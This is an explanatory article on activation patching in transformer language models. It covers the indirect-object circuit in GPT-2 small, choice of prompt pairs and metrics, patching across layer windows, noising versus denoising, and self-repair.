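# Activation patching in transformer models: localising behaviour, its pitfalls, and guards against off-target damage

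## Transformers, circuits and the idea of localising a behaviour

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. Researchers run the network on one input and store some of its internal values, called activations. They then run it on a second input, overwrite the matching activations with the stored ones, and measure how the output changes. If overwriting one part flips the answer, that part held information that the answer depends on. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks compute their outputs. It is mostly applied to transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

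The results of overwriting part of a model are easy to misread. The output can change because that part produces the behaviour being studied, or because overwriting it damaged the model in a way that would have spoiled any answer. A part can also matter without any single overwrite revealing it.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary that could come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, since adding the same number to every logit doesn't change them. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

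Between tokens and logits lies the residual stream. The model converts each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each of these adds its output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a running sum:

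stream after layer *n* = embedding + all attention outputs up to layer *n* + all MLP outputs up to layer *n*

Each layer takes its input from the residual stream ("reads") and adds its output to it ("writes"). The stream itself does no processing, so whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position it computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from that position and every earlier one. The better the match, the more weight that position receives, and the head is said to "attend" to positions with high weight. The head then uses these weights to take a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values, and writes the result to the stream at the position of the query. One pair of matrices determines where a head attends, and another pair determines what it copies from there.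 An MLP block works on one position at a time, passing that position's vector through a wide layer of neurons with a nonlinear function. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes attention as mainly routing and combining information, and MLPs as often transforming features and recalling facts.

The additive design makes patching practical. Apart from a normalisation step, the map from the final stream to the logits is linear, so each component makes a separable contribution to each logit, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A component here means any part a researcher can intervene on, whether a head, an MLP block, a neuron, or a direction in the space of activations. An experimenter can replace one term of the sum without changing the others at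 that layer. But every later component computes its output from the altered sum, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting patching results.

### Behaviours and circuits

In this work, "behaviour" means a set of input–output pairs on a stated set of prompts. Barez and colleagues note that circuit research likewise defines a capability by a dataset of queries that exercise it.

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" should end in "Mary". The researchers generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with common first names, places and objects, and tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They scored it by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the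 logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts the difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, with most of the rest going to words that were neither name.

Any claim about the behaviour depends on the choice of prompts. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, the model ranked the wrong name higher on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) therefore limit every patching result to the distribution of prompts used to obtain it.

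Researchers can treat a model as a graph, with components as nodes and the routes from one component's output to another's input as edges. A circuit is the part of this graph that they claim produces a given behaviour. It need not be the smallest such part, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that much of the literature does not claim that it is.

Localisation identifies where a behaviour happens, but Barez and colleagues warn that it does not explain what the parts compute. A component with a strong causal effect may hold only a small piece of the mechanism, and the size of the effect does not show what that piece does.

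### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. They worked backwards from the logits, but the computation is easier to follow from input to output.

The circuit starts at the second "John". Three duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John" and write to the residual stream that the name is a repeat and where it appeared before. Four induction heads produce the same result indirectly. Induction heads are known for continuing repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they raise the score of B at the next A. They depend on previous-token heads, which copy information about each token to the position after it. The circuit has two of these. In the example sentence, they copy information about the first "John" to "went", and the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went".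 Unusually, the model uses the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John" rather than as a prediction that "went" comes next.

Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the last word of the prompt, "to". They attend to the second "John" and pass on the information that earlier heads wrote there. This changes the queries of the next heads, which then attend less to "John". Wang and colleagues found two signals in the S-inhibition output, one for the name itself and one for its position. They patched in outputs from sentences with one or both signals altered and estimated that position contributed 2.31 to the logit difference and the name 0.99.

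Three name mover heads, also at "to", then produce the answer by attending to the earlier names and copying whichever one they attend to. Because "John" is suppressed, they mostly copy "Mary".

The remaining two classes complicate this account. The two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, whereas the regular name movers raise it. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedging helps the model avoid large penalties when it is wrong. McDougall and colleagues later identified one of them, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), as a copy-suppression head, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) still uses that head and the published circuit as test cases. The last class is the eight backup name movers, which take over when an experimenter disables the regular ones. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only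 5%, a sign of redundancy.

Different experiments supported the claims about which heads matter and what they do. Path patching, a variant that lets a changed activation act only along chosen connections, identified heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as pushing the output towards the right name. It could not show that they work by copying, so Wang and colleagues tested that separately. They took the residual stream at a name's position, applied the head's value and output matrices as if the head attended perfectly to that name, and converted the result to logits. For the name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The evidence for some of the other labels is weaker, and the paper lists checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads that Wang and colleagues did not have time to run.

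They also left the MLP blocks intact, so the circuit explains what the attention heads contribute but relies on the MLPs without explaining their role. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first destroyed the behaviour.

It also describes only one model. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, that differed only in random seed. All ten reached 91% to 99% accuracy on IOI. The researchers replaced the outputs of a set of heads, at the last word, with those from a prompt that had a different answer. They counted the set as carrying the answer if the model then favoured the other prompt's name more than 90% of the time. One head was enough in two runs, four runs needed two heads, and three runs needed three. In the last run, no pair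 was enough, and the smallest set found had five heads. Similar accuracy on a task is therefore weak evidence that a circuit found in one model exists in another, even one with the same architecture and training recipe.

### Why reading the activations is not enough

Reading activations takes less work than changing them. The usual tool for reading them is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations at one place in the model. A successful probe shows that the information is present there, but not whether any later component uses it.

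Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, showed that a probe can decode a property accurately even when the model barely relies on it. They studied BERT, a model that predicts missing words, at the point just before its word-prediction layer. A linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. They then projected out of the activations every direction that such a probe could use. Word-prediction accuracy did not fall, going from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing coarse part-of-speech information, which the probe decoded with 92% accuracy, cut word-prediction accuracy to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 90%. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with importance to the task, though six points are too few to establish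 much.

Their removal method was imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with two newer methods and found that, in two of three cases, deleting random directions hurt the model more than the original method did. This should lower confidence in findings that a model uses a property. Excess damage is less of a concern for the phrase boundaries, because removing them did no harm. However, the removal may have left traces that a linear probe cannot detect.

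### Origins in causal mediation analysis

The logic of patching is older than transformers. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl considers a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The total effect of the drug is the difference in outcome between treating and not treating. What Pearl calls the natural indirect effect is the part that runs through aspirin. It is the change in outcome, compared with no treatment, when the drug is withheld but each patient gets as much aspirin as they would have taken with the drug. The natural direct effect is the change when patients get the drug but their aspirin is held at the level they would take without it. Aspirin is the mediator, the intermediate variable that transmits part of the drug's effect.

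This is mostly a thought experiment with patients, because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. But anyone with access to a neural network's internals can run it on two inputs, record every intermediate value and combine values from the two runs at will.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this to study gender bias in GPT-2 and related models. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, and this change is the total effect of the edit. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept the sentence about the nurse and set that one neuron to the value it takes in the sentence about the man. This is an activation patch, and Heimersheim and Nanda list causal mediation analysis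 among the technique's synonyms, along with interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation.

To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and swapped "she" for "he". Patching the attention weights of 10 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of patching all 144. They took this as evidence that the bias is sparse, meaning that a few components account for most of it. The search for small circuits depends on results like this.

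They also found that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear. In general, the two effects need not add up to the total. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. If the patient gets the drug without aspirin, nothing happens, so the direct effect is zero. If the patient gets aspirin without the drug, and aspirin does nothing by itself, the indirect effect is also zero. The total effect is not zero, because a treated patient takes both.

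## How an activation patch is made and its effect measured

A patching experiment starts from two prompts that differ in one respect. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a researcher might pair that prompt with "The Louvre is in", which should lead to "Paris". The first is the clean prompt, the one that elicits the behaviour. The second is the corrupted prompt, a matched version with a different right answer. The experiment then takes three runs:

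1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, overwriting one activation with the saved clean value. Every later layer then computes from the altered value.

If the third run shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", the patched-in activation held information about the landmark that later layers used. Researchers call this denoising, because it puts clean activations into a corrupted run. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to find which ones break the behaviour.

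The two prompts have to line up token by token. If one landmark's name takes three tokens and the other's takes two, the positions after the name no longer correspond. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, therefore built 145 pairs of factual prompts, with both prompts in each pair having the same number of tokens. The model should also get both prompts right, since otherwise there is no clear behaviour to restore. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, studied how two vision-language models read values off bar charts, and kept only the pairs that both models answered correctly. This filter limits the findings to charts that the models can already read. When the researchers changed the scale of the vertical axis, one model got both charts right in only 72% of pairs.

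A single patch is rarely informative, so researchers repeat the third run for every layer, position or head of interest and plot the effects as a heatmap. They can skip the positions before the prompts first differ, where the activations are identical in both runs because tokens only receive information from earlier tokens. The sentence about Mary and John has about 14 tokens and GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so patching each head at each position takes about 2,000 runs for one prompt pair.

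Attribution patching avoids most of this computation by using gradients. It measures how fast the score starts to change as an activation moves towards its replacement value, and assumes that the rate stays constant. This assumption fails badly for a few components. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the method's error, according to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026).

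### What to overwrite

The coarsest common patch replaces the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and with it everything the model has computed at that point. A large effect therefore shows where the relevant information is at that depth, but not which component put it there. Overwriting the stream at the last position after the final layer always restores the clean answer, because the next-token logits depend on nothing else, so only earlier patches are informative.

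Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran such a sweep in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. Instead of using a second prompt, they corrupted the first by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings, a method with its own problems. The probability of the right answer averaged 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones. Restoring a single residual-stream vector, at the subject's last token and layer 15, recovered 8.7 of the roughly 18.6 percentage points lost. They also found strong effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which they thought unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there.

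Overwriting the output of one attention head or MLP block is a narrower test, because it replaces only what that component adds to the residual stream and leaves the rest corrupted. Researchers can narrow the test further by patching single neurons or directions. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and moving to finer components once it is clear where to look.

A sweep over layers and positions can suggest a route that information takes through the model. In one test, Niu and colleagues swapped the entries in a chart's legend. Patches to the legend's part of the image worked best in early layers. In middle layers, patches to the words in the question that named the data series worked better, and in late layers the final token mattered more. Niu and colleagues point out that these results alone don't establish that information moved from the legend to the question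 and then to the final token, because each patch was a separate experiment. They therefore combined two patches, restoring the legend in an early layer and then resetting the series words in a deeper layer to their corrupted values. The reset weakened the effect of the first patch, and resetting control positions had much less effect.

### Choosing the prompt pair

A patch can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two prompts. If a component has the same activation in both runs, overwriting it changes nothing, even if the model relies on that component.

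The prompt "The Colosseum is in" is in English, names a particular landmark, and calls for a location. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the choice of second prompt determines which of these features a patch picks out. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark and the recall of facts about it. Pairing it with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" traces the language, and the machinery for recalling the fact may be the same in both runs. To find what determines the attribute the model looks up, they suggest pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of".

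This selectivity is patching's main advantage over deleting a component, which can disturb all of these at once. But it also means that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", for example, won't find components that recognise political leaders in general or prepare the model to name a country.

A prompt in the indirect object task can be corrupted in many ways. The table below adapts a list by Heimersheim and Nanda to the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". The middle column gives the two names in the opening clause, then the name of the giver.

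| Change to the prompt | Names | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | Mary, John; John | |
| New names in the same pattern | Alice, Bob; Bob | Where the model represents the names |
| The other person gives | Mary, John; Mary | The indirect object's name and position |
| The two names trade places throughout | John, Mary; Mary | The indirect object's name, since its position stays fixed |
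| A third person gives | Mary, John; Alice | The fact that a name is repeated |
| Three unrelated names | Alice, Bob; Charlie | All the parts that depend on the names or the repetition |

The choice of corrupted prompt has a large effect on which heads are detected. Zhang and Nanda patched every head in GPT-2 small and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted the prompt by changing the giver from "John" to "Mary", they missed two of the three name movers, the heads that copy the answer to the output. When they instead kept the giver and replaced the two earlier names with random ones, they detected all three name movers but none of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from "John". This makes sense because "Mary" no longer appears in the corrupted prompt, so the name movers can't copy it even if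 they are steered correctly. Patching in a name mover's original output can still restore the name, because the head had already copied it from the original prompt.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found a similar dependence when they patched in the noising direction. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, one of the induction heads ranked second among all 144 heads. When the corruption only swapped the names, all four induction heads in the circuit dropped out of the top 26. A prompt with swapped names still repeats a name, so patching the heads that help detect repetition has less effect.

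Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for exploration, because these help narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend varied prompts that change everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

Results also vary between pairs of the same kind. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effects of individual connections in GPT-2 small, one prompt pair at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. This variation is a good reason to average over many pairs, but averaging didn't make the resulting circuits stable. The researchers repeatedly resampled their datasets with replacement and searched for a circuit each time. Across three models and three tasks, two such circuits shared on average 56% of their combined connections.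 The researchers tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Part of the variation comes from their search method, which used gradient approximations that are noisier than exact patching.

### Turning the output into a score

The raw effect of a patch depends on how far apart the two prompts were to begin with. Researchers therefore often report it as a fraction of that gap:

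normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference, "Rome" minus "Paris", is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The normalised effect is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5, so the patch closed half of the gap. A score of 0 means no change from the corrupted run, and 1 means a return to the clean value. Scores can fall outside this range. A patched value of −3 would give a score of about −0.17, and a value of 5 would give about 1.17.

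Several components can each score 0.5, and their scores need not add up to 1, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that a component accounts for half of the effect. It also does not mean that the two answers are equally likely. In the example, the patched model's odds are already 2.7 to 1 in favour of "Rome".

When the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is small, dividing by it inflates the pair's score. If one pair has a gap of 6 and a gain of 3, and another has a gap of 0.5 and a gain of 1, their scores are 0.5 and 2. The average is 1.25, which looks like more than full recovery, whereas dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 0.62. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) deals with this by discarding pairs with small denominators, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one test.

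Zhang and Nanda traced an extremely sharp peak at certain layers of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, to a similar cause. The peak appeared when they applied a metric that Stolfo and colleagues had used for arithmetic problems. The metric divides the change in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. The corrupted probability was usually tiny, so the division magnified the differences between layers.

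The experimenter must also choose which wrong answer to compare with the right one. In the Colosseum example, it is the answer to the corrupted prompt. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies how an irrelevant number in a prompt can pull a model's estimate towards it, so its wrong answer is the option that matches that number. When a question has four options, there is no single obvious wrong answer to use. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the right option's logit relative to the average of all four. This detects components that help by lowering the logits of the wrong options.

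Answers longer than one token need another adjustment, because two answers may share a first token, as the numbers 41 and 47 might. Niu and colleagues summed the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer, giving the model the answer's earlier tokens before scoring each one. They used the difference between the two totals in place of the logit difference.

### How the metric changes the result

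The normalised effect can use any measure of performance, and five are common. The logit difference subtracts the logit of a chosen wrong answer from that of the right answer. Probability and log-probability score the right answer against the whole vocabulary. Accuracy records whether the model ranks the right answer first. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much the whole output distribution differs from the clean run's. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of clean to patched probability over all tokens, weighted by the clean probabilities. A successful denoising patch reduces this divergence.

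The logit difference suits transformers because their components' direct contributions to the logits roughly add up. A head that directly favours "Mary" over "John" by one logit adds about 1 to the difference, regardless of the other heads' outputs. A head that raises every name's logit equally adds nothing, so the metric separates the choice between names from the tendency to produce a name at all.

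Probability behaves differently, as the table shows for a patch that raises the right answer's logit by 2 and leaves all the other logits unchanged.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 1.17% | 1 point | 1.99 |
| 14% | 55% | 41 points | 1.36 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points | 0.01 |

The logit difference rises by 2 in every row. Adding 2 to a logit multiplies the odds of that answer by about 7.4. The probability barely changes if it starts near 0% or 100%, but changes a lot if it starts in between. A plot of probabilities can therefore show a sharp peak where the underlying contributions are fairly even. Log-probability follows the logit closely while the answer is unlikely, then flattens as the answer approaches certainty.

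Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate how metrics can differ using GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference corresponded to a jump in probability. Probability and log-probability both levelled off soon after. The rank of the right answer changed around layer 15, when that answer overtook its last competitors, but did not reflect the changes at other layers.

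Accuracy and rank change only when the correct answer's logit passes another token's, so they can hide or exaggerate a component's effect. Suppose three heads each add 1 to the logit difference, which is −2.5 in the corrupted run. Restoring any one head raises it to −1.5, the model still answers wrongly, and all three heads appear irrelevant. Restoring all three raises it to 0.5, and the model answers correctly. If the corrupted run had started at −0.5, restoring any one head would have corrected the answer, and each would have appeared decisive, even though the heads' contributions are the same in both cases. Accuracy is more useful for checking whether the model still answers correctly with a finished circuit.

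Measuring probability can also miss heads that lower the right answer's score, such as the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by changing the giver to "Mary" and measured the probability of the original answer. It averaged only 0.03 in the corrupted run, and since a probability can't go below zero, no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Effects across all heads had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015, so a negative head had to reach −0.027, two standard deviations below the mean, to count as detected. Head 11.10, one of the two, scored −0.022 and was missed. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, the starting probability was just 0.0005, and they detected neither head. The logit difference has no such floor, and with it they detected both heads under both corruptions.

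The metric also affected where Zhang and Nanda located factual recall. Meng and colleagues had argued that MLP blocks retrieve a fact mainly at the last token of its subject. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs at every position in GPT-2 XL and summed the effects over all layers. The total at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the subject with noise, as Meng and colleagues had, the ratio was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, which means the middle tokens had the larger effect on the second metric. The evidence that the last token is special is therefore much weaker by logit difference, the metric Zhang and Nanda recommend.

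On other tasks the metrics partly agreed. In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by replacing the year, they detected five helpful heads by logit difference, four by KL divergence and three by probability. The other two metrics also detected the three heads found by probability. KL divergence also flagged a harmful head that the other two did not. It can do this because it measures any departure from the clean output, but that also makes it sensitive to changes unrelated to the task.

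The choice of metric doesn't always matter much. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with a measure of similarity to a particular internal vector, on a single instruction-following task in Llama-3.1-8B. The two metrics produced nearly identical heatmaps of important heads and neurons.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, which takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree. The logit difference can still rise when the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's logit doesn't rise, so they advise checking each logit separately. A patch that damages the model can produce the same pattern. *Test, then Route* (2026) partially guards against this by counting a patch as flipping the answer only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 30% of the probability.

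### Patching several layers at once

Restoring a single layer sometimes has little effect. Meng and colleagues found that restoring one MLP or attention output at a time had generally negligible effects, and suspected that the information builds up over several layers. They therefore restored ten consecutive layers at a time and plotted each result near the middle of its window. Sliding this window through the model produced a clear peak for MLPs at the subject's last token, where the average gain reached 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

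The MLP peak in the plot appears at layer 17, but the patch behind it covers layers 13 to 22, so the peak is evidence about that whole range. Layer 17 may contribute no more than its neighbours.

Windows also make peaks taller, partly because the effects of the layers add up. If five neighbouring layers each have an effect of 0.04, a window over all five would show 0.20 even if the layers worked independently. To test whether addition explained the whole increase, Zhang and Nanda patched each MLP layer separately, summed the effects within each window, and compared these sums with the effects of patching the windows jointly. They used noise corruption and the probability metric, as Meng and colleagues had. The joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers showed only a weak peak, around layer 15, when patched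 one at a time.

They offer two possible explanations for the extra height. When a researcher restores only layer 15, the MLPs in the next few layers still read a partly corrupted stream and add more corrupted information to it. Restoring those layers too keeps that information out. The layers in the window may also carry out a step together that none of them can complete alone. In either case the joint effect is real, but crediting it to one layer is a mistake.

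Vaidvanathan and colleagues express this mathematically for noising. The effect of patching a set of components equals the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group. These terms can be negative, so a joint patch can also have less effect than the sum. In GPT-2 small, they replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit with values from a prompt with three unrelated names, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, but replacing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68.

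Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) follows this advice. Single-layer patches had only marginal effects, so the researchers patched two-by-two blocks of hidden states, but no larger, because larger blocks might inflate the plots. Comparing several widths also helps check whether the window itself produces the pattern. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), three-layer windows gave the same overall pattern as single layers, so the window probably did not produce it.

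## Necessary, sufficient and redundant components

Denoising and noising can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Denoising, which patches clean activations into a corrupted run, tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising, which patches corrupted activations into a clean run, tests whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

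A finding that a component is necessary or sufficient holds only for the prompts in the experiment. For example, a component that handles the language of the sentence will look unnecessary if both prompts are in English.

### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with an imaginary circuit in which components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. Suppose C needs clean input from both A and B, which makes it an AND gate. Corrupting any of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising finds them all. Denoising only A or only B doesn't restore the behaviour, because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C.

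In an OR gate, C needs clean input from only one of A and B, and the results reverse. Denoising any of the three components restores the behaviour. Noising A or B alone has no effect because C still receives clean input from the other, so noising identifies only C. In a transformer, an AND gate can arise when one head depends on the output of an earlier head, and an OR gate can arise when two heads perform the same function in parallel.

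A second imaginary circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random English words. Noising the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word breaks the completion, but only denoising the neuron restores it. The neuron needs both words, and denoising the head or either embedding restores only one.

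| Circuit | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|
| AND gate | A, B and C | C |
| OR gate | C | A, B and C |
| "Nobel Peace Prize" | Both words, the head and the neuron | The neuron |

The neuron passes the denoising test even though it performs only part of the computation. The model computed the neuron's clean activation from the two clean words and the head's clean output, so the patch also carries information from them. In general, a successful denoising patch shows that the necessary information has reached a component, but not that the component produced it.

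Heimersheim and Nanda suggest replacing only one of the two words to separate the earlier parts. If the corrupted prompt keeps "Peace" and changes "Nobel", denoising the head is enough to restore "Prize". If it keeps "Nobel" and changes "Peace", the head is already copying the right word, so patching it changes nothing, but denoising the embedding of "Peace" restores the answer.

In 2025, Chen, Zhu and colleagues added a third type, the adder gate, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Each input to an adder makes its own contribution, and the total shrinks as inputs drop out. Noising and denoising both find these inputs, so the researchers could classify connections in GPT-2 small by searching for a circuit once with each method. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and adder if both did.

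Cutting one or two connections into the same component tested the AND, OR and adder labels on the IOI task. Cutting one connection did about as much damage as cutting two for AND gates, but little damage for OR gates. For adders, the second cut made the damage much worse. In the published IOI circuit, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. Adders contributed much more to the output than either other type.

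These labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps more, some adder connections will appear only in its circuit and be mislabelled as AND connections. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the two circuits about the same size. They also acknowledge that other arrangements may exist, such as XOR, where either input works alone but the two together do not.

### When patching and deletion disagree

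Components can be sufficient but unnecessary even if they do nothing more complicated than add up. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows this by comparing two interventions: patching a component and deleting its contribution. The model is a sum:

F(x) = F₀(x) + α₁(x)v₁ + α₂(x)v₂ + … + αₖ(x)vₖ

Here *x* is the prompt and F₀ is the part of the computation that the experiment leaves alone. Each remaining term comes from a "carrier", such as an attention head. Carrier *i* writes in a fixed direction vᵢ, with a strength αᵢ(x) that depends on the prompt. A linear readout converts the sum into a score, whose sign decides between two answers. One unit of vᵢ changes the score by βᵢ.

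Now take two prompts, a donor with a positive score and a receiver with a negative one. The theorem gives the exact effect of each intervention on the receiver's score:

- Patching carrier *i* changes it by βᵢ × (αᵢ(donor) − αᵢ(receiver)).
- Deleting carrier *i* changes it by −βᵢ × αᵢ(receiver).

Patching measures how much the carrier differs between the two prompts, and deletion measures how much it contributes on one of them. Either effect can be large when the other is zero. For example, if βᵢ is 1 and a carrier has strength 2 on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, but deleting it lowers the score by 2.

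The opposite disagreement needs several carriers. Khemais gives a construction that works for any number from two up. With three carriers, each has β = 1, a strength of 1 on the donor and a strength of −0.5 on the receiver, and the rest of the model adds 0.5 on both prompts. The donor's score is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5.

| Intervention on the receiver | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 | −1 |
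| Patch one carrier | 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Delete one carrier | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Delete all three carriers | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Patching any one carrier flips the answer, but deleting any one does not. Each carrier is sufficient and none is necessary.

The same numbers also behave like an OR gate. Replacing the value of one of the donor's carriers with the receiver's value lowers the donor's score from 3.5 to 2, and replacing two lowers it to 0.5. The score turns negative, and the answer flips, only when all three are replaced. This pattern appears only in the sign of the score. Each patch moves the score itself by 1.5 in either direction, so a researcher who measured the score would detect every carrier by either noising or denoising.

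The theorem assumes that deleting one carrier leaves the others unchanged, but in a real transformer, later components read the altered stream and respond to it. Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained to look up a value in a short list, where a marker showed whether the query was the key itself or a coded version of it. Across 39 sets of deletions in five networks, the simple model predicted the answers less well as the interactions between carriers grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A cutoff that had separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 sets failed on the full 39.

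In another network trained on this task, patching the first layer's MLP flipped the answer 85% of the time. Deleting the corresponding directions from its weights left the network correct on 57% of the receiver-type prompts. This disagreement between the two tests is weak evidence for the three-carrier case, because the deletion did a lot of harm, given that Khemais only analysed networks with at least 95% accuracy, and because the search had found just one sufficient component in that network.

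### Self-repair

Removing one carrier in Khemais's model never changes how the others behave. In trained language models, however, later components often compensate when a researcher ablates an earlier one, an effect called self-repair.

Wang and colleagues first saw signs of redundancy when they disabled the three name movers in the IOI circuit and the logit difference fell by only 5%. With those heads still disabled, they repeated their search for heads that directly affect the logits, and called the eight strongest new ones backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy them, and two copy "John", the wrong answer.

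Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

One study compared two measures of each layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt and all later layers are recomputed. If later layers only relied on the replaced output, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect. It was smaller for most prompts and layers.

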